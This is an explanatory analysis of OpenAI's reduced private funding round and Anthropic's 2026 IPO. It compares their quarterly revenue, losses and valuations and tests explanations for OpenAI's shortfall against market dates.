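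The private sale brought in $26 billion, more than OpenAI's reduced target. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought shares at the IPO price. These shares carry no votes but otherwise have almost the same rights as those sold to the public, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Nvidia and Microsoft, which had both backed OpenAI in March, were now putting new money into its rival Anthropic. They might not have invested that money in OpenAI otherwise, since a supplier may want a stake in each of its big customers.

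### Revenue and losses over the same three months

Anthropic's accounts let investors compare the two companies over the same quarter. The OpenAI figures below come from press reports and are approximate. The last row divides each valuation by four times the quarter's revenue.

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 49% | 47% |
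| Operating costs | $23.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.35 | $0.03 |
| Valuation in November | $1.25 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| Valuation compared with revenue | 31 times | 22 times |

On these figures, OpenAI was asking investors to pay about 40 percent more per dollar of revenue for a company that was growing at about the same rate and losing far more money.

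The two companies count revenue differently, which exaggerates the gap in price. OpenAI's annualized revenue for September was $50 billion by its own method and $70 billion by one closer to Anthropic's. If the same ratio held for the whole quarter, OpenAI's quarterly revenue by that second method was about $14 billion, and its $1.25 trillion valuation was 22 times annualized revenue, the same as Anthropic's. At $1.4 trillion it would have been 25 times. So, leaving losses aside, the lower price was in line with what stock market investors paid for Anthropic four weeks later.

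The choice of accounting method does not affect the gap in operating losses, because it changes revenue and costs by the same amount. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without these charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

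Anthropic's net loss looks much worse, at $23.3 billion for the quarter and $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. Most of this comes from its convertible notes, which are debt that holders can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, the shares it might have to hand over did too, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Anthropic's $104 billion is therefore not directly comparable with OpenAI's $13.5 billion, which is a different kind of loss over a different period.

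Anthropic has some of the same weaknesses as OpenAI. Its growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, and price reductions and discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters. It has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is more than the $750 billion in OpenAI's latest reported forecast. Investors who preferred Anthropic may have thought it better able to pay for such large commitments, since its revenue already covered nearly all its operating costs.

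### Testing the explanations against the dates

The third column below compares the Composite's close each day with its 6 October record, using the closing levels and percentage changes in the market reports.

| Date | Event | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Worst week since June ends | Down 5% |
| 21 October | Last close before the price cut | Down 3% |
| 22 October | OpenAI's price cut reported | Down 6% |
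| 26 October | Anthropic's S-1 published | – |
| 29 October | Alphabet falls 12.6% | Down 5% |
| 30 October | OpenAI's cut in the amount reported | Down 8% |

OpenAI probably chose the $1.25 trillion price before the market fell on 22 October, when the Composite was only about 3 percent below its record. If the market caused the 11 percent price cut, OpenAI's investors must have reacted much more strongly than investors in the index as a whole. That is possible, because the Composite includes many companies that have little to do with AI. Chipmakers fell more than 15 percent in October and were already down at least 8 percent before the last day of the month. Young also places the price cut in the middle of a sell-off in AI shares.

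The news on 8 October of OpenAI's lower revenue figure may also have contributed to the fall in the market, since Wheatley's headline attributed a drop in AI stocks to it. The effect on the wider index was small, though. The Composite ended that week less than 1 percent below its record, and most of the fall came later.

Anthropic's public filing came four days after OpenAI's price cut, so it can't have caused the cut, but expectations about the filing might have. The press had figures from a draft by 24 October, when *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss* (Ishtiaque, 2026) put Anthropic's first-half revenue at $16.3 billion. Investors who owned shares in both companies may have known more, and earlier.

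The fall in the market better explains the cut in the amount. People with knowledge of the round told the Financial Times that investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares sold off, which is more direct evidence than the dates. The dates are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the Composite closed on Thursday 29 October slightly higher than a week earlier, despite the collapse in Alphabet's shares. The big fall came on the day of the deadline, too late to affect anyone who had already decided. Earlier in the week, however, Anthropic had published its accounts, and the collapse in Alphabet's shares had shown how investors might punish heavy spending on AI.

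Some explanations for OpenAI's difficulties apply only to November. Landymore mentions fears of regulation after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, and Oreskovic mentions a change of leadership at Nvidia. Both events came after OpenAI had cut its targets, so they could not have caused either cut, though they could have discouraged later buyers.

The stock market then recovered a little. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 2.5 percent in the week ending 13 November, its biggest weekly gain since August, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Street notches winning week after series of turbulent days* (2026). But AI shares were still weak, and the Nasdaq 100 was 13 percent below its peak when Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November.

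If investors had been holding back cash for Anthropic's IPO, OpenAI should have found it easier to raise money afterwards, but on 1 December it was still struggling to fill its round. Less than two weeks had passed since the listing, which is a short time to negotiate a private investment. Even so, a simple shortage of cash seems an unlikely explanation. At the bottom of the price range, the orders for Anthropic's shares were worth about $400 billion, more than four times what it sold to the public. Investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of it, so much of that demand may not have been real. But even if only a tenth of the unfilled orders were genuine, they came to more than $30 billion, over three times what OpenAI still needed.

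### Was OpenAI the "biggest loser"?

Landymore reports that an investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". Another investor told the newspaper that the "air has come out of the bubble", which suggests that the whole industry, including OpenAI, was losing value.

The prices fit the second view. Anthropic listed 25 percent below the $2 trillion valuation investors had expected in the summer, more than OpenAI's reduction of 11 to 17 percent. The comparison is loose, because $2 trillion was an expectation and OpenAI's $1.4 trillion was an asking price, but both companies sold shares for less than was hoped a few months earlier. Reuters drew the same connection in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, reporting that sentiment toward AI companies had cooled over the previous month.

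Both companies' shares had also risen by similar amounts since their previous rounds. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion after its May round. Its valuation, excluding new money, rose by roughly 43 percent between then and the IPO, compared with 47 percent for OpenAI since March.

Investors ordered far more of Anthropic's shares than it was selling, while OpenAI couldn't find another $9 billion. A general fall in AI valuations doesn't explain this difference, because both companies should then have struggled after lowering their prices. The difference in their losses and the freedom to sell Anthropic's shares at any time are both plausible reasons for investors to prefer Anthropic, but the reports don't show which mattered more.

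The investor's remark is therefore probably right about OpenAI's position after Anthropic's IPO, but the IPO did not cause the original shortfall. OpenAI had secured only $11 billion by 31 October, almost three weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. The prospect of the listing may already have put some investors off. Once it was complete, anyone considering OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in December could buy Anthropic shares on the open market instead.
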